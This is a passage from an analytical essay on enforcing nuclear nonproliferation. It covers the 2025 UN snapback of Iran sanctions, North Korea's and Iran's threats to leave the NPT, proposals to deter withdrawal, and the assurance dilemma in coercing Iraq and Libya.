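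Iran took a step towards meeting the European demands. On 9 September in Cairo, it signed an agreement with the IAEA to resume cooperation. Russia said the agreement covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed. Later that month, France's ambassador replied that Iran had still not resumed cooperation or revealed where the enriched uranium was. Iran had also proposed "intermediate options" instead of the negotiations with the United States that the Europeans wanted.

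The concession suggests that the threat had some effect, though Iran may also have hoped that a show of cooperation would divide the council. Iran had strong reasons not to concede more. It was already under severe American sanctions, so it had less to lose from the UN's. And if it disclosed where its uranium was, Israel or the United States might bomb the site.

On 19 September, the council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

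Russia's ambassador argued that there were no legal or procedural grounds for a snapback, and said the three European states were themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. Britain's ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant. Paragraph 11 of the resolution supports the British view. The deal itself gives some support to the Russian view, because it calls for the complaining state to describe the good-faith efforts it has made to exhaust the dispute procedure.

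A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deadline to 18 April 2026. The proposal failed, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Slovenia, which voted against, said an extension should come with precise conditions for Iran. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (midnight GMT), the time Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) had given in advance.

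### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia's ambassador had said the day before, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran hold that Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025, ending all UN restrictions. The Europeans hold that the UN sanctions are back in force and that every country has a duty to apply them.

This time UN officials accepted the notification. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* notes that the Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force on 27 September, and restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees it. The European Union reimposed its own sanctions within days.

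Israel and the United States attacked Iran early in 2026, and Iran struck back at neighbouring countries. On 14 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting and open 60 days of negotiations, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). The memorandum did not bring a lasting peace, and by mid-September the war was at a stalemate after more than six months.

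The dispute over the snapback had also made the negotiations harder. Iran wanted economic relief, but formally lifting the UN sanctions would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia and China maintained that the sanctions were not in force.

The two sides fought in the council over whether the sanctions committee could do its work. In March, Russia and China tried to stop a discussion of the committee and lost by 11 votes to 2, Dawn reported. In June, they objected to a meeting on Iran and lost by the same margin. They could not use their vetoes because both votes were procedural. On the day of the June meeting, eight governments, including France, the United States, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all countries to apply the sanctions in full, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*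 (2026).

In September, the UN's Iran sanctions committee still had no chair and no panel of experts to investigate breaches. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. A day later, Russia and China opposed a push to get the committee working (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

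On 17 September, the United States asked the council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Guterres had proposed members for the panel after the sanctions returned, but they were never approved. Russia's ambassador said the extension had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal. The American representative said the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners.

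France suggested monitoring the sanctions from outside the UN instead, as a group of countries had done for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions there in 2024. By 1 October, Washington was promoting a new multilateral body for Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Such a body can publish evidence, but it cannot require Russia or China to act on it.

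Neither side had changed its position by December 2026. Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) reported that, after another council meeting on the subject, Iran's deputy ambassador again called any attempt to implement Resolution 2231 "legally invalid" and thanked Russia and China for opposing the meeting.

### How much the snapback achieved

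The snapback was an advance on what happened over Syria. Three states restored UN sanctions in 30 days against the wishes of two permanent members, and the UN's officials and most of the council accepted the result. Russia and China had agreed to this in 2015, when Iran's violation was still hypothetical and the deal offered them something in return, but they would almost certainly not have agreed in 2025.

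The threat may also have deterred violations before anyone carried it out. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran kept to the deal's main limits in the first years. But Iran was also receiving the deal's rewards at the time, so its compliance is weak evidence that it feared the snapback.

The procedure did not make a hesitant government more likely to start it. A snapback raises the chance that punishment follows detection (q in the earlier model) by preventing other states from blocking the penalty, but that chance stays low if the states that can start it would rather wait. The Europeans waited six years while Iran openly exceeded the limits. They had reasons to wait, since a snapback would end a deal they still hoped to save, and Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

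The Europeans must have been more reluctant to use the snapback because it could only restore all the old sanctions together, and could do so only once. A procedure that restored sanctions in stages would have let them reimpose some when Iran first exceeded the limits in 2019.

The sanctions also needed people to run them, and Russia and China could still obstruct their appointment. The snapback restored the committee but could not fill its posts, and renewing the experts' mandate required an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. A better-designed agreement might appoint the experts when it is signed and keep them in office unless the council votes to dismiss them.

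No wording could have made Russia and China enforce sanctions they rejected, because as permanent members of the Security Council they can veto any penalty for ignoring the council. Their refusal matters more for some sanctions than others. Western banks can freeze Iranian assets without Russian help, but an arms embargo achieves little if Russia is willing to sell weapons.

Iran did not return to compliance after the snapback, but nobody can say how it would have responded to sanctions alone. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites two months before the Europeans started the snapback, and they attacked again within six months of the sanctions' return.

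### Violations that enforcers keep quiet

A snapback begins with an accusation, and a government that knows about a violation may prefer to stay silent. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that well-informed states sometimes hide what they know about a violation to protect the agreement.

In their model, an enforcer discovers that one state has broken the rules and decides whether to show the evidence to another state that has complied so far. If the enforcer can make the violator stop, it reveals the violation, because the other state then has nothing to fear. If it can't, the news may lead the other state to break the rules too, either to defend itself against the violator or because it concludes that fewer countries respect the rules than it had thought. The enforcer therefore keeps quiet if its silence would be enough to keep the other state in compliance.

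Carnegie and Carson tested this on declassified American documents about secret nuclear programmes. They concluded that the United States had hidden what it knew about five countries: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. By 1969, American officials had decided that Israel had a weapon and that no pressure would make it give the weapon up. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that if this became public, Arab states would seek a bomb or Soviet nuclear protection, and countries elsewhere would be less willing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

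The United States shared its evidence about South Korea and Taiwan, which it expected to give in. It expected Brazil to resist but shared its evidence about Brazil anyway, because Argentina seemed unlikely to respond by building a bomb.

The Israeli case is strong evidence because officials stated the motive themselves. The Pakistani case is less clear because the war in Afghanistan gave the United States a separate reason not to act.

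Secrecy of this kind prevents an automatic penalty from starting. Countries that know the enforcer hides some violations also have less reason to be reassured when it reports none. Inspectors who must report what they find would have less room to keep secrets. Resolution 2231 required the head of the IAEA to tell the council about serious concerns, but only a participating government could start the 30-day period. A future agreement could let the inspectors' report start it instead, if members were willing to give up the choice of whether to do so.

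## What if the violator threatens to leave first?

A violator can also threaten to leave, either to avoid punishment or to win concessions. If it leaves, its promise not to build the weapon ends, and inspectors usually lose their right to be in the country. Germany, Italy and Japan all left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War. According to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), leaving spared them even the League's mild sanctions.

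A short calculation shows why such a threat can protect a violator. Let P be what the enforcer expects to gain by punishing the violator, and M what it would lose if the violator left. Let x be how much the punishment raises the chance that the violator leaves. The enforcer does better to punish only if

P > xM

If P is 3 and M is 10, the violator is safe from punishment once the enforcer believes that punishing it would raise the chance of it leaving by more than 30 percentage points. But the threat protects the violator only while it stays, because once it has left, the enforcer has already lost M and no longer has this reason to hold back.

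Like the ABM Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave over "extraordinary events" that jeopardise its supreme interests. The member must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* traces most of this wording to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, which did not involve the council. American and Soviet negotiators added the council to give it time to respond to a dangerous withdrawal. Brazil complained that this narrowed the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed that it did.

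### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When the IAEA began inspections in 1992, its measurements suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to see two undeclared sites. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity.

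The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council in April. Bunn and Rhinelander write that most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China opposed this, so the council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. North Korea refused. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended its notice a day before it would have taken effect. It had obtained direct negotiations with Washington and an American assurance against the threat or use of force, and it had still not let the inspectors into the two sites.

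In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The fuel itself contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Clinton administration began seeking UN sanctions and prepared for an attack on the site. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

Former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang in June 1994 and reported that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was ready to negotiate. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to stay in the NPT and to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant under inspection. The United States promised to arrange the construction of two power reactors less suited to making bombs, and to supply fuel oil until the first was finished.

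The freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years, a substantial achievement. It is hard to say how much the American threats contributed, since North Korea was also being offered reactors and oil. North Korea could also take back nearly everything it gave up. The spent fuel stayed in the country, and North Korea regarded its notice of withdrawal as paused.

### Leaving with a day's notice

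In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea later denied having said so. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil in November, and by the end of the year North Korea had ordered the inspectors out and begun to restart its reactor. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was ending what it called its "moratorium" on withdrawal. It claimed that it could leave the next day because it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

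The UN Security Council did nothing about the withdrawal. China again insisted on negotiations and hosted several rounds without much progress. Christopher Ford, a former US official responsible for nonproliferation, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the treaty's members could not agree whether North Korea had left. At their conferences, North Korea's name plate stayed behind the chair's desk instead of on display.

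North Korea extracted plutonium from the stored fuel and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It banned the sale of heavy weapons, luxury goods, and nuclear and missile technology to North Korea, and froze the assets of people and companies involved in its weapons programmes. It also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and required it to comply with the NPT's obligations in the meantime.

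Bunn and Rhinelander had argued the year before that the council could do this, because a state's right to leave the treaty does not limit the council's power to deal with threats to peace. But the council did not use that power until three years and nine months after the withdrawal, when North Korea already had a bomb. Further sanctions, up to 2017, did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

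### Why the threats to punish North Korea failed

Nobody had told North Korea what would happen if it left the NPT. The treaty sets no penalty for withdrawal, and the Security Council had never agreed on one. China had weakened the council's response ten years earlier, so North Korea could reasonably expect it to block sanctions in 2003.

The United States had few good threats of its own. It traded very little with North Korea, and it had already stopped the fuel oil shipments, the main benefit North Korea was receiving from the Agreed Framework. An attack would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. In early 2003, the United States was also about to invade Iraq.

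Threatening penalties earlier might not have been enough. Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father, had seen the United States prepare to overthrow Iraq's government, which it accused of hiding weapons, and he may have wanted a bomb whatever the consequences. But a threat of sanctions backed by China, which supplied much of North Korea's fuel and food, would have been a far better test of whether North Korea could be dissuaded.

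*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* judges the treaty more favorably. It argues that inspections worked because they exposed the violation and gave other states grounds to act, and that the treaty was not designed to enforce compliance. This fits 1993 and 1994, when the inspectors' evidence led to negotiations and a freeze. But in 2003, other states already knew that North Korea was leaving and had the fuel to make bombs, so better detection would have changed little.

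### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has hinted since at least 2005 that it might follow North Korea out of the treaty. The threat became more prominent after the Israeli and American attacks of 2025 and 2026 and the IAEA board's referral of September 2026.

The Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) reports that on 20 September an Iranian member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to leave the NPT. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would not leave, on the instructions of more senior officials. He thought that Iran should withdraw only if it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could be damaging.

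Israel National News (2026) reported on 29 September that Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, had said parliament would consider withdrawing from the NPT. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reports that by November, calls to reconsider membership had spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader.

The government was more careful. In early October a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, whether the government meant to use the bill to pressure the IAEA. He called the debate very serious but said that Iran was a member "for now" and knew its obligations, according to Sputnik's Persian service (2026). Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported on 1 November that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had suggested Iran could withdraw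 if military attacks on it resumed.

On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026). Baghaei said the same day that the country's leaders had not decided to leave (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026).

Rezaei's version is the most useful to Iran as a threat because it specifies what would trigger an exit and implies that Iran will stay if the United States and Israel hold back. The bill in parliament strengthens the threat by making a quick exit look possible. Since the country's leaders decide whether to leave, they can let parliament threaten without committing themselves.

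### What Iran gains by staying

Iran already has much of what it would gain by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also said it was firmly committed to resuming its inspection obligations once conditions allowed. By staying in the treaty, Iran can keep inspectors away from its most sensitive material and still claim the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear technology.

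Iran could also lose diplomatic support by leaving. Russia and China have defended it in the UN Security Council, but Melnikova (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that they do not support withdrawal. If Iran left anyway, they would find it harder to argue that its programme was peaceful.

The notice period is another reason to wait. For three months, Israel and the United States would know that Iran was leaving, and they might attack before it could build a bomb. North Korea could rely on its artillery near Seoul to discourage such an attack. Iran has no comparable protection, as the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed. Ardestani's preference for leaving only once Iran has a weapon therefore makes sense from Iran's point of view. Withdrawal at that point would come too late for the other members to stop Iran from building a bomb.

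Iran's threat to withdraw has had limited success. It was one reason the European governments delayed the snapback, but they eventually carried it out, and the threat did not prevent the attacks either. Repetition has probably weakened it too, since Iran has been hinting at withdrawal for more than twenty years.

Iran's threat to leave has also lost force because there are fewer inspections left to end. In the earlier calculation, M is smaller if the inspectors can see very little, but it is still far from zero because other states might follow Iran out. Ford thinks the leaders of Saudi Arabia and Turkey might consider leaving the treaty, particularly if Iran went first.

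### Making withdrawal less attractive

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prompted a series of proposals to make leaving harder or attach heavier consequences to it. Most would affect only a state that leaves after violating the treaty.

The simplest response is to hold a state that withdraws responsible for what it did as a member. Helfer notes that this is already the general rule, because leaving a treaty ends future obligations but does not excuse past violations. In 2004, France proposed that NPT members apply this rule to withdrawals from the NPT. Germany went further and suggested that a state in breach should have no right to leave.

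Either rule would stop a violator from claiming that withdrawal cleared it of past violations, and would give other states a legal basis for penalties after it left. But someone has to decide that the state broke the treaty. Ford points out that the IAEA can find a breach of an inspection agreement but has no power to find a violation of the NPT itself, so governments must judge that.

A second proposal is to make the departing state return the nuclear equipment and material it acquired as a member, or at least stop using it. In 2009, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1887, a non-binding resolution that encouraged suppliers to insist on this. Ford wants suppliers to write the condition into every contract. If a buyer refused, suppliers would have reason to suspect its intentions before they sold it anything.

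North Korea would have lost little this way. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it with uranium from its own mines. Iran could lose Russian fuel for its power station at Bushehr, but it builds its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The threat would be much stronger against a country that depended on foreign suppliers for its whole programme.

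Inspections could also continue after withdrawal. Most NPT members sign inspection agreements that lapse if they leave the treaty, but an older type of agreement covers particular plants and materials whether or not the country is a member. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, has proposed that this older type take over automatically for the most sensitive plants. Ford reports that Goldschmidt also wants exporters to demand such lasting inspections before they sell any nuclear technology.

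A determined government could still expel the inspectors, and inspectors could not reach a covert programme at a site they did not know about. But expelling them would be a fresh violation, so the government could no longer claim that it had left lawfully. Lasting inspections would also weaken the threat to leave, because the enforcer would lose less if the violator carried it out. If the inspections cut M from 10 to 5 in the calculation above, the violator would have to convince the enforcer that punishment raised the chance of its exit by more than 60 percentage points, rather than 30.

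Other proposals would involve the UN Security Council automatically. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that any notice of withdrawal should trigger a council review. A panel of former ministers and presidents appointed by the UN secretary-general wanted inspectors to check at once whether the departing state had complied. Goldschmidt would have the council decide, before the next crisis, that withdrawal by a state already in breach of its inspection agreement is a threat to international peace.

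These proposals would guarantee a meeting, and perhaps an inspection, but any permanent member could still veto a penalty. A design like the snapback would be stronger, because penalties would take effect at the same time as a violator's withdrawal unless the council voted to stop them. China and Russia would have to agree to this before they knew which country it would apply to.

The NPT's members could also close the loophole that North Korea used, by agreeing that a state that suspends its withdrawal notice must give a full three months' notice again before leaving. This would place almost no burden on members that comply with the treaty. It would probably not have changed the outcome in 2003, since the Security Council failed to act for years, but a more united council could use the extra time to respond.

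### Why the rules have not changed

Ford wrote around the start of 2022 that Resolution 1887 was the only action anyone had taken on these proposals. He blames Russia and China most. In his view, they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies, so they do not want to make leaving harder for countries such as Iran.

Their record in the council supports part of this, because China shielded North Korea and both have shielded Iran. But their opposition to an Iranian withdrawal suggests that they would rather keep such states in the treaty, even though they may object to punishing a withdrawal. If so, they might accept measures such as continued inspections more readily than automatic sanctions.

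Many non-aligned countries object for another reason. They see the NPT as unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. They do not want to give up their right to leave while those five have failed to disarm. Ford thinks they misread the treaty's history, but he acknowledges that they hold the view sincerely and that limiting the measures to violators has not persuaded them.

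Ford therefore suggests that concerned countries act without the others. They would announce together that they will respond to dangerous withdrawals, and pass laws imposing mandatory sanctions on violators that leave. This would avoid the veto and make the penalty clear beforehand. But it would leave out China, whose trade mattered most in North Korea's case. Governments might also waive the sanctions when they needed the violator's help, as American presidents did with Pakistan.

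### Would states join a treaty they could not leave?

Helfer explains why prohibiting withdrawal, the most direct solution, could backfire. Governments don't know how a treaty will turn out, and an exit clause limits the risk of joining. More will therefore join a treaty they can leave, and they may accept stricter obligations. If leaving is too hard, some will stay out, and others may join and then break the rules when compliance becomes too burdensome.

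Easy exit has a drawback too, because a member that expects others to leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient has less reason to spend money on complying or to rely on their promises. Helfer concludes that negotiators have to make exit hard enough to discourage opportunists without deterring potential members, but he doubts that they can strike this balance precisely.

Exit clauses don't lead to constant departures. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is a normal part of treaty practice. Yet North Korea is the only country to have announced that it was leaving the NPT. This may be partly because the other members value the treaty and partly because a state that can leave later has less reason to leave now.

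The length of the notice period may matter as much as the right to leave. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those with notice periods longer than twelve months than those with exactly twelve. A long notice period limits a government's own freedom to leave, but it also protects that government against sudden departures by other members, which may explain the preference.

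Only about 2 per cent of the treaties, or roughly a dozen, had such long periods, so the finding rests on few examples. States also preferred the kinds of exit clause they had signed before, which could make them less willing to accept a new and stricter design. But the result fits *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), an earlier study of 86 agreements on various subjects. Peacock and colleagues report that it found longer notice periods in agreements whose members had more to gain by cheating, which makes the NPT's three-month period look short.

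But a long notice period also binds members that follow the rules, and if the technology moves fast, they may need to respond to a cheat or an outsider before the period ends.

There is also a moral argument for allowing withdrawal. Ford imagines that America's alliances have collapsed and that a country such as Estonia or Taiwan faces invasion by Russia or China. He would not want to tell its people that they must forgo the one weapon that might save them. When he wrote, he thought no country had made a serious case that it was in this position.

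Iran can now make a version of that argument, since two nuclear-armed states have bombed it while it was a member of the NPT. Baghaei says Iran fully met its obligations and was attacked anyway, but the IAEA's board has found that it did not meet them. Applying a rule that punished only violators for leaving would require settling this dispute first. The UN Security Council is the obvious body to do so, but it cannot even agree whether its sanctions on Iran are in force.

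## Why would a violator stop if it expects punishment anyway?

Iran says its enemies attacked it even though it had complied. A government that believes this has little reason to give in to the next threat.

The earlier condition for exit threats works for any penalty. If H is the harm the penalty would do to the violator, complying is better if

(p − a)H > f

As before, p is the chance of the penalty if the violator carries on, a is the chance if it complies, and f is what its programme is worth to it. A harsh penalty can make up for a weak assurance that complying will prevent punishment, provided the violator thinks a is lower than p. If it thinks they are equal, no penalty is harsh enough to make it give up the programme.

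### Does power help or hurt?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a state that would easily win a fight is more likely to carry out its threat, but also more likely to make another demand after the first one succeeds. The other side then has less reason to think that giving in will end the matter. Power could therefore make coercion easier or harder. They argue that a strong state can reduce the fear of further demands without making its threat less credible if it has a record of leaving others alone once they comply.

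A survey experiment in March 2018 tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would start provoking American forces in the East China Sea. At random, some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

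Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand and how likely it was to do so if the United States gave in. They also chose a response on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

| Average change in | If China was stronger | If China had kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
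| Belief that China would carry out its threat | +0.40 | About 0 |
| Confidence that China would hold back if the United States gave in | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power increased the credibility of China's threat about twice as much as it reduced the credibility of its assurance, so on balance respondents were more willing to give in to a stronger China. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible without changing the credibility of the threat.

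Cebul and colleagues note that more power might backfire if the threat were already convincing, but their typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to carry it out. If more power raises the chance of punishment for continuing (p) from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of punishment even after stopping (a) from 0.2 to 0.3, the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 0.4. But if p is already 0.95, it can hardly rise, and the same increase in a narrows the gap.

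The experiment is good evidence that people weigh the assurance as well as the threat. It is a weaker guide to covert programmes, partly because the respondents were ordinary citizens. Giving up a claim to some islands is also simple and visible to everyone, whereas a government that ends a secret weapons programme has to admit what it did and then prove that nothing is left.

### Why enforcers punish states that comply

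Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, examines this problem in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. When an enforcer makes its threat more believable, it tends to make its promise not to punish a state that complies less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. For example, an army on the border can back up a demand, but the state facing it may suspect that the army will invade even if it complies.

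Even an enforcer that means to keep its word may leave sanctions in place after a violator meets one demand, because other demands remain unmet. South Africa's white government saw little point in giving up its nuclear programme when it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. An enforcer can avoid this problem by attaching a separate penalty to each demand.

An enforcer can also lose control of the decision to an ally or a legislature that wants more, so it needs to show the violator that it can restrain them. The enforcer may also change its mind if the violator's confession is worse than it expected. It can reduce the violator's fear of this by saying how much it already knows.

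By Pauly's count, 15 of 21 attempts to coerce states over nuclear programmes won some concession. This is a much higher success rate than the three in 22 that Miller counted for sanctions, partly because Pauly includes military threats and counts partial or temporary concessions. Pauly's evidence that assurances were decisive comes from what governments said and did as their fears changed, not from this count.

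### Iraq: nothing to gain by confessing

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made lifting sanctions on Iraq conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war, so it had much to gain from relief. It destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, but it did so secretly and declared only what it thought the UN already knew about.

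In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam Hussein complained to his advisers in August 1991 that he had given up everything and had not received "even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, but the sanctions stayed. France and Russia wanted to lift them in stages as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

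In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq assumed he would reveal everything, so it released a mass of documents and blamed him for hiding them on his chicken farm. Among other things, it admitted putting biological agents into missile warheads. According to Pauly, the CIA concluded years later that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean. At the time, the disclosures persuaded Western governments that Iraq was good at deception and had more to hide.

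According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), further confessions by Iraq made it less likely that the sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials, who kept acting as though they had something to hide even after he ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully (Belfer Center, announcement of Braut-Hegghammer's talk *Cheater's Dilemma*).

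American policy gave Iraq little reason to keep cooperating with weapons inspectors. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam Hussein told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. The Iraq Liberation Act, which made the overthrow of his government official American policy, followed in October and confirmed the Iraqi leaders' existing belief that compliance would not end the sanctions.

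Iraq's leaders also feared that the inspectors were helping Washington organise a coup. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections for this reason, not to hide weapons, and they treat it as a case of the transparency–security trade-off. The fear had some basis, since American officials later admitted that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. Sanctions relief alone could not have removed this fear, because cooperating with inspectors was itself dangerous for Saddam.

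Saddam did let inspectors return in November 2002, as the United States prepared for war. Pauly concedes that the assurance dilemma does not explain this, because Saddam had received no better assurance than before. By then, his actions may not have mattered. In March 2003, President George W. Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq, but said privately that American forces would enter even if he left.

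Whether earlier compliance could have prevented the invasion depends on why Bush ordered it. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and the other thinks it mainly wanted to extend American dominance. If the second school is right, disarmament would probably not have saved Saddam. Even if the first is right, he would have had to prove that he no longer had weapons he had secretly destroyed twelve years earlier.

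### Libya: a bargain that lasted eight years

Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, also had good reason to distrust the United States, which bombed one of his homes in 1986 and wanted him overthrown for years afterwards.

Bargaining became easier in 1998, when the United States and Britain separated their main demands. Libya could end the UN sanctions by handing over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It handed them over in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Libya had to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes to end the American sanctions.

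At first, Libya expanded its nuclear program despite fearing punishment. Qaddafi became more afraid of American force after the attacks of September 2001, but within months Libya paid at least $100 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology, sold it the plant.

In early 2003, Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam approached British intelligence, and secret talks began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. For months, Libyan officials denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In October, American and British intelligence officers intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They did not announce this publicly, but they showed Libya's intelligence chief their proof. Within two weeks, Libya let in a team of experts.

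The Libyans still held back much of the nuclear programme. In November, the Americans gave them a personal letter from Bush and a recording of Khan discussing the programme with a Libyan official. The next month, Libya handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. The two governments had also kept the talks secret from people who might wreck them, including Israel's leaders and John Bolton, a hard-line official at the State Department.

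When American soldiers captured Saddam in mid-December, Qaddafi hesitated. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, called him and promised a positive response from both governments if he clearly admitted to the programmes and gave them up. Libya announced on 19 December that it would do so. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and by September of that year everything Libya had bought from Khan had left the country.

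Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the war in Iraq with making Libya give in. During the 2004 election campaign, Cheney often pointed out that it had done so five days after Saddam's capture. *Who "Won" Libya?*, by Jentleson and Whytock, contrasts this view with others that emphasise the secret talks or Libya's internal politics and economy. Sanctions had hurt Libya by keeping it from modernising its oil industry, and by 2003 it was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s.

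Pauly thinks the assurances were essential. Libya had revealed the most secret parts of its programme before Saddam's capture, and the capture nearly ended the deal. This is a strong reply to Cheney, but the war may still have mattered. Seif al-Islam made his approach while the United States was openly preparing to invade Iraq, and those preparations may well have prompted it. The invasion probably made Qaddafi both more eager for a deal and more afraid of a trap.

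Much of the evidence about Qaddafi's fears comes from his son and from the American and British negotiators, all of whom had reason to stress each other's good faith. Nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's records.

### What Qaddafi's fate taught others

In 2006, Britain promised in writing not to use force against Libya. When Libyans rose up against Qaddafi in 2011, the United States, Britain and other NATO countries bombed his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

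The memoirs that Pauly compares suggest that the 2003 bargain hardly came up when President Barack Obama and his advisers debated whether to intervene. A few junior officials warned that an attack might convince countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. Obama and his senior advisers gave more weight to preventing a massacre and supporting democracy in the region.

North Korea's foreign ministry soon declared that the West had tricked Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Opponents of nuclear disarmament have cited the case ever since. But it is hard to show that Libya's example changed any government's decision. North Korea had tested its first bomb five years before Qaddafi's death. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, complained that the United States had a reputation for "backpedaling on its commitments", but Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme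 in 2015.

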